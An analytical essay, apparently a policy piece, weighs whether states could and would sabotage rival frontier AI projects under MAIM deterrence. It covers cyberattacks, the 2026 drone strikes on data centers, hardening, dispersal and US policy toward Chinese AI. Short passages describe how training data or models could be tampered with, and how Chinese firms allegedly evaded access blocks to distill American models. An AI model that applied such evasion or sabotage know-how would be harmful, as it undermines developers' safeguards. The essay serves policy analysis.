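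Even Stuxnet had a limited effect. Abecassis writes in his essay for MIRI that it probably hit 11% of the vulnerable centrifuges, or about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 that Iran had installed. Estimates of the delay vary widely. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration's internal estimates put the delay from the whole campaign of cyberattacks at 18 months to two years. Skeptics noted that Iran's enrichment soon recovered. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Iran's capacity had grown during the period when Stuxnet was supposedly limiting it.

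The same proportion of damage would delay an AI project only slightly. Suppose an attack destroys 11% of a data center's chips at the start of a 100-day training run, and the developer can't replace them. If training speed is proportional to the number of chips, the run takes 100 ÷ 0.89, or about 112 days. Delaney's estimate for MAIM requires a delay of at least six months. To stretch the run from 100 days to 280, saboteurs would have to destroy about 64% of the chips.

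Attackers could corrupt the model instead of the hardware, but Abecassis thinks that backups would limit the damage. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training and regularly save copies, so they can return to the last good copy if they discover a problem. An attack that goes unnoticed for three weeks therefore sets the project back roughly three weeks, plus the time to find the cause. He also expects malware that destroys hardware to reach only part of a large project, because the equipment varies and several organizations may operate it. Once the operators notice the attack, they can switch off the power to the rest.

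Abecassis has seen the same pattern in two tabletop exercises that simulated a crisis between governments. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. He has not yet seen a scenario where hacking, or even physical strikes, stopped AI development altogether. He calls this a limited sample, and an exercise's results depend heavily on what its designers assume about sabotage.

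Backups are a weaker defense if someone has tampered with the training data or software, because the same data or software will corrupt the restored model. Suspicion can also do more harm than the direct damage. Stuxnet's designers reportedly wanted Iranian engineers to blame themselves, and an AI company that stopped trusting its own code might spend months checking it. Destroyed hardware would hurt a Chinese developer more than an American one, because export controls make it harder for Chinese companies to replace the best chips.

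Defenses may also improve. Gekker and colleagues describe AI as an increasingly powerful aid to defenders, who use it to review code and spot unusual activity at a scale people could not manage. They say it also helps attackers find weaknesses faster, so the net effect is unclear. On present evidence, covert hacking could probably delay a frontier project by weeks, or perhaps months if the attackers were lucky or persistent. The estimated gap between released American and Chinese models in 2026 was three to seven months, so a delay of a few weeks would seldom change who was ahead.

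### What the silence proves

Covert sabotage might be happening without anyone outside knowing. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, as they reportedly did in 2025 when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips. Nobody has suggested sabotage in that case, but outsiders would have had trouble detecting it. A company that found evidence of sabotage might keep quiet to protect its reputation, and its government might classify the evidence. Sabotage can also stay secret for years. The security company Symantec traced an early version of the Stuxnet malware to 2007, three years before anyone identified it.

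The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no covert sabotage of frontier AI is under way. If someone starts with a 30% credence that it is, and thinks such sabotage would have had a 20% chance of becoming public by now, then the probability of sabotage that has stayed secret is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability of no sabotage is 0.7. Seeing no public case should lower their credence from 30% to 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.70), or about 26%.

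The result depends on both assumptions, neither of which anyone can measure:

| Initial credence in sabotage | After silence, if it had a 20% chance of becoming public | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 23% |

If sabotage is easy to hide, a lack of reported cases barely changes people's beliefs about whether it is happening. Critics of MAIM therefore can't treat the lack of reports as proof that governments are unwilling to carry out sabotage. Supporters can't cite secrecy as evidence that sabotage is happening either, because a lack of reports always makes it at least slightly less likely.

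The pace of AI development is better evidence about whether sabotage was slowing the leading projects. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the 30% credence refers only to sabotage effective enough to slow those projects, and progress this fast would be half as likely under such sabotage, the 26% falls to about 15%. Weaker sabotage could have continued unnoticed, but it would have given American developers very little reason to hold back.

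## What attacks on data centers showed

Physical attacks on data centers are easier to detect than sabotage by hackers, which can stay secret for years. In 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centers with drones in two separate wars. None of them was trying to win an AI race, but the damage and repairs provide better evidence than anything earlier about whether a state could physically disable a rival's AI project.

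### Missiles and burial

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver in flight. They estimate that building data centers underground would take three to five times as long as a standard build, adding several years, and would raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would struggle to cool the world's largest supercomputer underground, or to expand the site if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Burial would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

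The paper cites no source for these figures. As a rough comparison, Huawei took 20 months to get from cleared land at Horinger to a working first building. Three to five times as long would be five to just over eight years, so a developer that started digging when the paper came out in March 2025 would open its site between 2030 and 2033. If the estimates are roughly right, an American developer only a few months ahead of China would lose its lead long before a buried site opened.

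According to news reports, all of the 2026 attacks covered here involved drones. The attacks show that drones were enough to disable sites whose owners had not prepared for war. But drones are generally much slower than hypersonic missiles and easier to shoot down, so the attacks can't show whether a well-defended site would survive a strike by a major power.

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

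The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, Amazon's cloud computing business said that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). A third drone strike landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged infrastructure there. Connor Martin's October article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, adds that the strikes disrupted the power supply and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage.

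Amazon warned on March 3 that recovery would be slow, and six months later it was still not complete. Amazon divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centers with separate power and cooling, so that one zone can fail without the others. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis* summarizes a September 15 statement in which Amazon said that customers had permanently lost the data they kept in one UAE zone and in every zone in Bahrain, and that it was still trying to recover data from two other UAE zones. Martin gives a slightly different account, writing that the company could not restore data held exclusively at two of the damaged facilities, and that most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still copy.

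A reported second strike on Amazon's Bahrain site, in July, remains unconfirmed. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from September, mentions only the March attacks when it lists the damage to Amazon's sites, and so does Martin. Customers lost their data in every Bahraini zone, which is a little surprising if the only strike was a near miss in March. A later strike would explain the loss, but this is a guess.

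Iran had economic and military reasons to attack these sites. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes a strategy of answering military force with economic harm, in which Iran also attacked its neighbors' refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions. In March, the Revolutionary Guards declared that organizations in the region linked to 18 American technology and AI companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and Intel, were legitimate targets, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026) by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) emphasizes the military motive more, arguing that Washington had used the data centers for both military and civilian purposes.

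### Russian strikes on Kyiv

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September. The Ukrainian prime minister, quoted by Первак in *У Києві у вересні через атаки РФ були пошкоджені близько 10 дата-центрів*, said that about ten data centers in Kyiv were damaged that month and that Russia was attacking digital infrastructure as systematically as it attacked the energy supply.

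The effects varied widely between companies. An attack on September 23 disrupted internet access for around 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers*. One provider, Utels, restored service to most customers in about two hours even though the data center holding its core equipment had lost power. Another, Pautina, temporarily lost nearly half its network. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) reports that Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites after a strike on September 25. A strike the next day forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down, and several television channels went off the air.

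Russia's defense ministry said that two of the data centers it hit had provided fast internet to the Ukrainian armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* reports that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, argued that the Kremlin had a broader aim of weakening Ukraine's economy, as it looked for other ways to defeat the country after setbacks on the battlefield.

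### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

Ukraine responded in kind between October 8 and 11, when its drones hit three of the six main data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Benson (2026) notes in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that Ukraine had been attacking infrastructure important to big Russian businesses for months but had not targeted their data centers before. The strikes shut down the sites at Sasovo and Vladimir and disabled part of the one in Kaluga. The following week, Ukraine hit a data center that Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, was still building. That attack illustrates the MAIM proposal's point that a site is already vulnerable during construction.

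Millions of Russians use Yandex every day, and many companies run their services on its cloud. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) lists failures in email, payments, taxis, news sites, an airport's website or services, and glucose monitoring for people with diabetes. Customers in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food.

To prepare for accidents, Yandex regularly rehearsed shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the work to the other five. Accidents rarely disable several distant sites in the same week, but an attacker can. After the third strike, Yandex put its cloud into emergency mode and advised customers to arrange backup capacity with its competitors. It had also changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for the results of drone and missile attacks.

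By November 10, within weeks of the strikes, Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). The other 2.84%, which Meduza estimates at roughly 100,000 terabytes, was permanently lost because the strikes had ruined the equipment and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. By early December, the company had restored access to 99.99% of the files in its consumer storage service, as the business daily Ведомости reported in *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

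Replacing hardware takes longer than restoring data. Experts told the newspaper Kommersant that replacing the damaged equipment would take about six months, and Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. In the Gulf, too, most of Amazon's customers were working again from other regions while Amazon's own sites there stayed disrupted. For an AI developer, the hardware matters much more than the data. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 2 terabytes. A saved copy of a training run is several times larger but still easy to keep in several places. The developer would therefore lose little of its past work, but it would need working hardware elsewhere to continue.

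### Whether any frontier training stopped

There is no public evidence that any of these attacks interrupted the training of a frontier model. Amazon's damaged sites provided general cloud services, and the sites in Kyiv mostly carried internet traffic, television and business data.

The closest case is Yandex, whose three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, train its language models and were all in data centers that Ukraine hit. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), which republishes an article from the outlet T-invariant, gives specialists' initial view that fire and smoke had probably done serious damage. The cooling systems used outside air, so they could have drawn soot into the electronics. Cleaning might take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips might take years.

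On October 26 Yandex said that all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them somewhere safer. The company had reason to reassure its customers and investors, and no public inspection has confirmed its statement. But Yandex knew what had happened to its own machines, while the specialists were relying on reports of the fires. Even undamaged computers need a working building to train a model, and Yandex acknowledged that the supercomputers were not yet back online 15 days after the last of the three strikes, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

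The strikes interrupted AI training, but not at the frontier. Martin cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. He expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further, because Russia can't easily replace the American-designed chips in these machines. He expects them to have a minimal effect on the global race.

The rescue of the supercomputers is also a small point against the claim that data centers are easy targets because they cannot move. Martin observes that a data center, unlike a bomber, cannot leave when threatened, but its chips can be moved. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that the three machines do not depend on one another, which presumably made them easier to move. A frontier developer would find such a move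 much harder, because very few other buildings could provide enough power at short notice for all the chips in a site like Colossus 2 in Memphis.

### What the motives imply

All three attackers treated data centers as part of an enemy's economy or war effort. None of their public statements mentions superintelligence, and the attacks can be explained without a fear of it. Russia and Ukraine chose sites that were important to daily life and communications rather than advanced in AI. The attacks therefore support the vulnerability premise but provide almost no evidence for the threat premise.

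Iran's threats come closer to MAIM. In April its armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE, a computing site that OpenAI and its partners were helping to build in Abu Dhabi, could be a target. The video included a map that purported to show the site's location, which was not public. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site was near an air base that hosts American troops. In October Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. Both threats were explicit, the first was against a named AI project, and the second was conditional. But Iran was trying to deter military attacks, and it did not ask anyone to slow down AI development.

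The attacks bear on whether the norm against striking data centers will change, as MAIM's proponents expect. O'Brien (2026), in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, argues that the Yandex strikes mark such a change. He expects states to see data centers as legitimate strategic targets from now on, and to attack them even in conflicts short of war. The first prediction already looks right for countries at war. MAIM depends on the second, which nothing has tested yet.

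Ukraine destroyed expensive computing equipment deep inside Russia, a nuclear power, without provoking a nuclear response. That should reduce the fear that any conventional strike on a nuclear state's data centers would end in catastrophe, but only slightly. Ukraine and Russia had been at war for more than four years, and long-range strikes had become routine. A first strike by China on American soil, in peacetime, would have no such precedent. Iran and Ukraine could also reach their targets with drones from nearby, whereas China would probably have to use long-range missiles to hit Tennessee, and Delaney warns that Washington could mistake them for nuclear ones.

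Ukraine answered the strikes on its data centers by striking Russia's. Hendrycks and colleagues want a clear escalation ladder so that a limited attack on an AI project stays limited. This exchange stayed limited in the narrow sense that Ukraine hit the same kind of target, but Yandex was a much bigger target than any Russia is known to have hit in Kyiv. A rival that badly damaged an American AI project would have to expect similar attacks on its own data centers, and possibly worse. The threat might still be worth making despite that risk if superintelligence were close.

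### The UAE's plans to harden its sites

The UAE instead began redesigning its sites. The UAE-US AI Campus, which the two countries announced in 2025, was to be a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of capacity, about four times the power supplied to Colossus 2's computers. Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that officials had been reviewing the plans since soon after Iran's attacks began. Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centers spread around the country.

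Officials were also considering building some sites underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Three sources said the new design included electronic jamming and interceptors against drones and missiles. It was also likely to include blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said only that work was going ahead as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details for security.

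These plans are limited evidence against the claim that hardening is infeasible. A wealthy government whose country was recently bombed thinks at least some hardening is worth doing, but the plans fall far short of what Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is going ahead with modifications, and only some later sites might go underground. Mines, bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe already house data centers, so burial is possible on a small scale. The dispute is over whether anyone can bury a site big enough for frontier training, and soon enough. Testing the claim would require knowing how the changes affect the project's costs and schedule, which Reuters could not find out.

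The paper's cost estimate is plausible given the available figures. At the price of the first phase, five gigawatts would cost about $150 billion above ground, so "several hundred billion" for a buried project of that size would mean that burial at least doubled the price. However, chips may account for much of the $150 billion, and the company would pay the same for them at any depth.

Partial hardening could make a physical attack less likely even if it could not stop a major power's most powerful weapons. Suppose interceptors and concrete protected a site from drones but not from hypersonic missiles. A rival could no longer damage one building with a small attack, and would have to choose between hacking and a major strike. Governments are less willing to launch a major strike than a small one.

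Hendrycks and colleagues foresaw hardening of this kind and recommended that states agree not to fortify their data centers. They compare such agreements to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses so that each country would remain vulnerable to the other. They warn that even rumors of hardening could convince a rival that a state was preparing a bid for dominance. But the UAE was protecting an investment from Iran, not preparing such a bid. If ordinary wars give every country with data centers good reason to protect them, hardening will spread whether or not anyone is racing, and it will become a poor sign of a state's intentions. An agreement between Washington and Beijing not to fortify their sites would also leave those sites vulnerable to everyone else.

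The places that came under attack had also done little to follow the paper's advice to build data centers away from cities. Russia hit data centers in Kyiv office buildings. Stargate UAE is next to a military base, so an attack on it would be hard to distinguish from an attack on the base.

### How an American site might fare

Nobody has attacked a large American AI data center, so its recovery time can only be inferred from other cases. The Yandex and Amazon cases suggest that heavy damage takes about half a year or more to repair. Sanctions made repairs harder for Yandex, and Amazon was working in a region at war. An American company in peacetime could get parts and contractors more easily, but its site might be many times bigger, and much of the electrical equipment for a gigawatt campus is custom-made. In the mid-2020s, American buyers often waited two years or more for the large transformers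 that connect such a site to the grid. If an attack destroyed both chips and electrical equipment, a delay of six months at that site seems likely, and a year or two is possible.

Martin says data centers are vulnerable because they are large, fixed in place, and made up of systems that depend on one another. The power disruption and water damage at Amazon's sites illustrate this interdependence. An AI site needs continuous power and cooling for every chip, so losing either can leave undamaged chips idle. This makes a site easier to interrupt than to destroy, though an interruption is also easier to repair.

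An attack can delay one site for much longer than it delays the country. Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly 6% of what the leading chip designers have produced worldwide. Losing it would severely harm SpaceXAI, which owns it, but five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, and several American developers train frontier models. If an attacker stopped only the leading developer, the second would take the lead, and the United States would fall back only by the gap between them, however long the repairs took. OpenAI estimated that this gap was four to six months when it was about to release its first reasoning model.

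A rival that wanted to hold back the whole country would therefore have to hit several companies at about the same time. The concentration of computing helps the attacker, because five companies and their main tenants are few enough to target. But each company has many sites, and a coordinated attack on dozens of buildings across the United States would look much more like the start of a war than the sabotage of one dangerous project.

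### Spreading the work across sites

Developers have begun to train models across more than one data center. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra on chips in several data centers, and Microsoft announced in November 2025 that a dedicated network would connect its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Training across sites is harder because the chips have to exchange updates constantly, and long-distance links are slower than the cables inside a building. Engineers can manage this with faster links or methods that need fewer exchanges, though training loses some efficiency.

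The protection this offers is easy to estimate for the 100-day training run discussed earlier, in which an attacker had to destroy about 64% of the chips to cause a delay of six months. Suppose the run uses equal sites, the attack comes on the first day, and the surviving sites carry on at full efficiency:

| Sites sharing the run | Sites to destroy for a six-month delay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
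| 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 |
| 20 | 13 |

An attacker would have to do much better than Ukraine did against Yandex. If Yandex's six sites were of equal size, losing two completely and part of another removed between a third and a half of its capacity. This overwhelmed Yandex, which had planned for the loss of one site, but the same proportional loss would extend the training run by only 50 to 100 days.

Spare chips could help more than extra sites. In an emergency, American companies could switch some of the chips that serve their customers to training. A developer that lost every training site but could borrow half as many chips as it started with could finish the run in 200 days, plus setup time. The delay would be a little over three months. Customers would suffer, as Yandex's did, but a government that believed superintelligence was near might well accept that.

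These estimates assume that the developer has planned for such losses. If training can continue only when every site responds, adding sites makes the run more fragile, because losing any one stops it. Yandex's experience suggests that companies prepare for the failures they expect. Dispersal also gives hackers more places to get in, and defenders must protect more sites with scarce interceptors.

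An intelligence recursion may be even easier to disperse than a training run. Much AI research consists of separate experiments that don't need to exchange updates, so a developer could spread them over many ordinary data centers with little loss of speed. A rival could then slow the research only in proportion to the computing power it destroyed, and it would have to attack data centers that also serve the public.

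## How Washington described and treated Chinese AI

By late 2026, the evidence that states could break into networks and wreck data centers was much stronger than the evidence that any government wanted to do so because of AI. The public evidence about US motives consists of what officials wrote and said about Chinese AI and what they let American companies sell to China.

### A scale for official language

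American officials use strong words about many foreign technologies, and a phrase like "national security" can accompany a tariff as easily as a war. A five-step scale makes it easier to compare statements by either government:

| Step | What an official is in effect telling the public |
|---|---|
| 1. Rivalry to be won | The rival might get ahead of us, so we must go faster |
| 2. Security threat to be managed | The rival could use AI to spy, steal or build weapons, so we must protect ourselves |
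| 3. Danger to national survival | If the rival succeeds, we could lose our independence |
| 4. Stated red line | We will not accept a particular act by the rival |
| 5. Threat of sabotage | If the rival does it, we will disrupt the project |

MAIM's threat premise requires a government to believe something like step 3 and be willing to act on it. The government could keep that belief private, but to deter a rival it must somehow convey a message like step 4 or 5.

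American policy on Iran's nuclear program, which MAIM's proponents consider a closer analogue than the Cold War, provides examples of the upper steps. In March 2012 President Obama said that his policy was to prevent Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, not to contain a nuclear-armed Iran, and that he would use force if necessary. His statements about prevention and containment are step 4. His statement about force goes beyond step 5, since he was threatening open military action.

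### The strategy documents

Six documents from October 2024 to March 2026 show how the government and its advisers framed the contest with China:

| Date | Document | Decisive words | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | National Security Memorandum on AI | Protecting American AI from foreign spies is a "top-tier intelligence priority" | 2 |
| November 2024 | US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, annual report | "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence | 1 |
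| March 2025 | Intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment | China wants to be "the world's most influential AI power by 2030" | 1 |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | "a race to achieve global dominance" | 1, and 2 on exports |
| December 2025 | National Security Strategy | American technology and standards should "drive the world forward" | 1 |
| March 2026 | National cyber strategy | A promise to secure "the AI technology stack" | 2 |

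The commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, proposed that Congress fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, with multiyear contracts for AI and cloud companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for supplies. It defined the goal as AI that would match or surpass people in every cognitive domain, which is close to what MAIM's proponents mean by superintelligence. But it wanted the United States to build such AI first and did not suggest stopping China by force. Hendrycks and colleagues objected to this plan in March 2025 because they expected rivals to respond with hostile countermeasures.

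The commission can only make recommendations. In November 2025 President Trump compared the Genesis Mission, a federal program, to the Manhattan Project, but the program applies AI to scientific research and is not a crash effort to build superintelligence.

The October 2024 memorandum came from the Biden administration and the later strategies from the Trump administration, so the mild language was not limited to one party. According to Gekker and colleagues, the memorandum made it official policy to protect American AI companies' intellectual property and infrastructure from foreign intelligence services, and the AI Action Plan warned against adversaries free-riding on American innovation. Both documents treat China mainly as a thief of American technology. MAIM is based on fear of a more serious threat, a rival that no longer needs to steal.

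The National Security Strategy is the most likely place to find language from step 3, because its purpose is to rank dangers to the country. It discusses China mostly in terms of trade, supply chains and Taiwan, and mentions AI as one of several technologies in which the United States should set the world's standards. The cyber strategy is more aggressive, promising offensive operations to change adversaries' behavior and leaving open the possibility of responding outside cyberspace. These threats are directed at governments and criminals that attack American networks, so a Chinese laboratory would not trigger them by building an AI system, however capable.

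### What Trump said about superintelligence

From September 2026, American policy constantly used the word "superintelligence" with a different meaning, as a name for AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that American documents would call AI "super intelligence" and that he would encourage the technology, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). Executive Order 14434 put the change into effect. The White House then said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By November, "Lead the World in SI" was first in the list of priorities on the White House website. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), on the same site, promoted an interview Trump had given from Shenzhen.

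A search of official texts for signs that Washington fears a Chinese superintelligence will therefore return hundreds of false matches. The new usage also causes a practical problem for MAIM, because an American warning to China not to build superintelligence would be meaningless if the term also covered chatbots and shopping recommendations. Officials would need another term for what MAIM's proponents have in mind.

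Trump's remarks belong almost entirely on step 1. On a mid-September trip to Ireland, he said he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). Taken literally, this is close to the stakes MAIM assumes, because the loser of such a contest might never recover. But Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the one MAIM recommends. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown the day before, and Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" bringing up "things that won't happen".

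Two weeks later he explained his reasoning more fully. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared fears about AI to climate change and other supposed hoaxes, and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out cooperating with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Trump had just finished a three-day summit with Xi in Washington. On the morning of their main meeting, he wrote that superintelligence would be "a big topic of discussion", but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). He probably meant that he wanted no agreement that would change the American lead. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military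 crisis communications. MAIM's proponents want talks of this kind, and either government could use such a channel to warn the other privately about a red line. However, the published agreement concerns accidents and misunderstandings and names no AI activity that either side would refuse to accept.

The U.S. position had not changed by November 19, when Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

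### The distillation accusation

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the harshest official account of Chinese AI companies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of systematically copying the abilities of American models through distillation. The agencies accepted that distillation is legitimate in research but objected to its scale and the evasion involved.

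According to the agencies, the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, through millions of requests. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They hid where requests came from by routing them through gray-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. They especially wanted the written reasoning that models produce before answering. DeepSeek allegedly used such material to train V3 and R1, the model that had surprised Washington in January 2025.

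Billions of tokens is a small amount compared with the trillions used to train a large model from scratch. DeepSeek reported using 14.8 trillion for V3, so even 10 billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. Copied reasoning can still be far more useful for training than ordinary web text, because it shows a weaker model how a stronger one solves hard problems. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and said it significantly shortened development and lowered its cost.

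The agencies described the danger as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". That is step 2 at most, since a country can lose its technological leadership and remain secure and independent. They thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than that it had ordered them. They recommended ways for organizations to reduce the effect of the campaigns, but did not propose any action against the Chinese companies' own computers.

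If the accusation is right, an American motive for sabotage is also less likely. A company that depends on copying a leader's models can easily stay close behind but will find it hard to overtake the leader. Washington could also slow such companies more cheaply and safely by helping American developers block the copying than by sabotage. This reasoning would fail if the copied models became good enough to do AI research by themselves, because the follower could then stop copying.

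### Chinese models inside American companies

Some members of Congress worried about dependence on Chinese AI as well as theft. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, 2026). They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

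Both remedies apply inside the United States. The first protects American systems (step 2), and the second is a plan to compete (step 1). A Chinese developer would lose some influence and possibly some revenue, but could keep training as before. The chairmen's concern is also hard to reconcile with a government close to sabotage, because many American companies were voluntarily building products on the Chinese models and the chairmen asked to restrict only some of that use.

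### What Washington let China buy

Export controls are the strongest action that Washington has openly taken against Chinese AI. The American government restricts sales of American technology, announces the restrictions in advance, and leaves everything China already owns in working order, so the controls are not sabotage. But they share sabotage's purpose of slowing a rival, and a government that can do this legally has less need to do it covertly.

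Controls also differ from a deterrent threat, because they do not depend on what the rival does next. Under MAIM, a state that stays short of the red line avoids attack. No Chinese promise about AI research would have lifted the chip controls, and when Washington did relax them, trade and lobbying were the reasons. The main decisions were:

| Date | Decision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
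| October 2022 | Ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips | In force, with many revisions |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20, a weaker chip made for China | Reversed in July 2025 |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved customers | Policy unchanged, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
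| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 licenses replaces a presumption of denial | In force |
| November 2026 | License requirement for foreign data centers that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies | In force since November 19, open for comment into January 2027 |

The decision to allow H200 chip sales to China is the most informative case. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, traces it to a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. Washington imposed a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way to China. A tariff makes sense if officials consider the risk of a sale acceptable and want a share of the proceeds, but it would be a strange response if they thought the purchase might threaten US independence.

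By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the export of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a House committee's figures in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so together these chips would have nearly three-quarters of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest site in Epoch AI's database. They would also raise ChinaTalk's estimate of the computing power inside China by almost half, if none of them were already included in it. Washington approved only about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell.

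The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military. Four months after another part of the government licensed these powerful chips, the security agencies publicly named Alibaba as one of the six companies that were copying American models on an industrial scale, and accused it of threatening American leadership.

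Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than Washington approved. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, or a tenth of the approved number. Around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On November 17 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them. It gave no reason, so the halt is weak evidence about American policy. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on these older chips were needed.

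The sales have a reasonable national security defense. Chinese developers that depend on American chips have less reason to buy from Huawei, and Washington can cut them off later. Officials may also learn who is using the chips through the license conditions. Someone who took MAIM seriously could accept this argument while superintelligence seemed distant. It becomes much less convincing as the danger approaches, because chips already in China keep working after sales stop, and American companies reported rapid progress toward automated research throughout 2026.

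### The November rule on remote access

The November 2026 rule is better evidence of official concern. The existing controls covered only physical shipments, so Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad. Under the new rule, exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already provide it have 90 days to get a license. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license because Washington thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on, though American-owned companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

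The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the official reasons. The bureau, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports, feared that advanced AI could help China develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, spy and disrupt networks, steal algorithms, and spread disinformation. These dangers are serious, but they all belong on step 2, because China could do each of these things with AI far short of superintelligence. The list does not include the danger at the center of MAIM, which is that a rival uses AI to build better AI until nobody can resist that rival.

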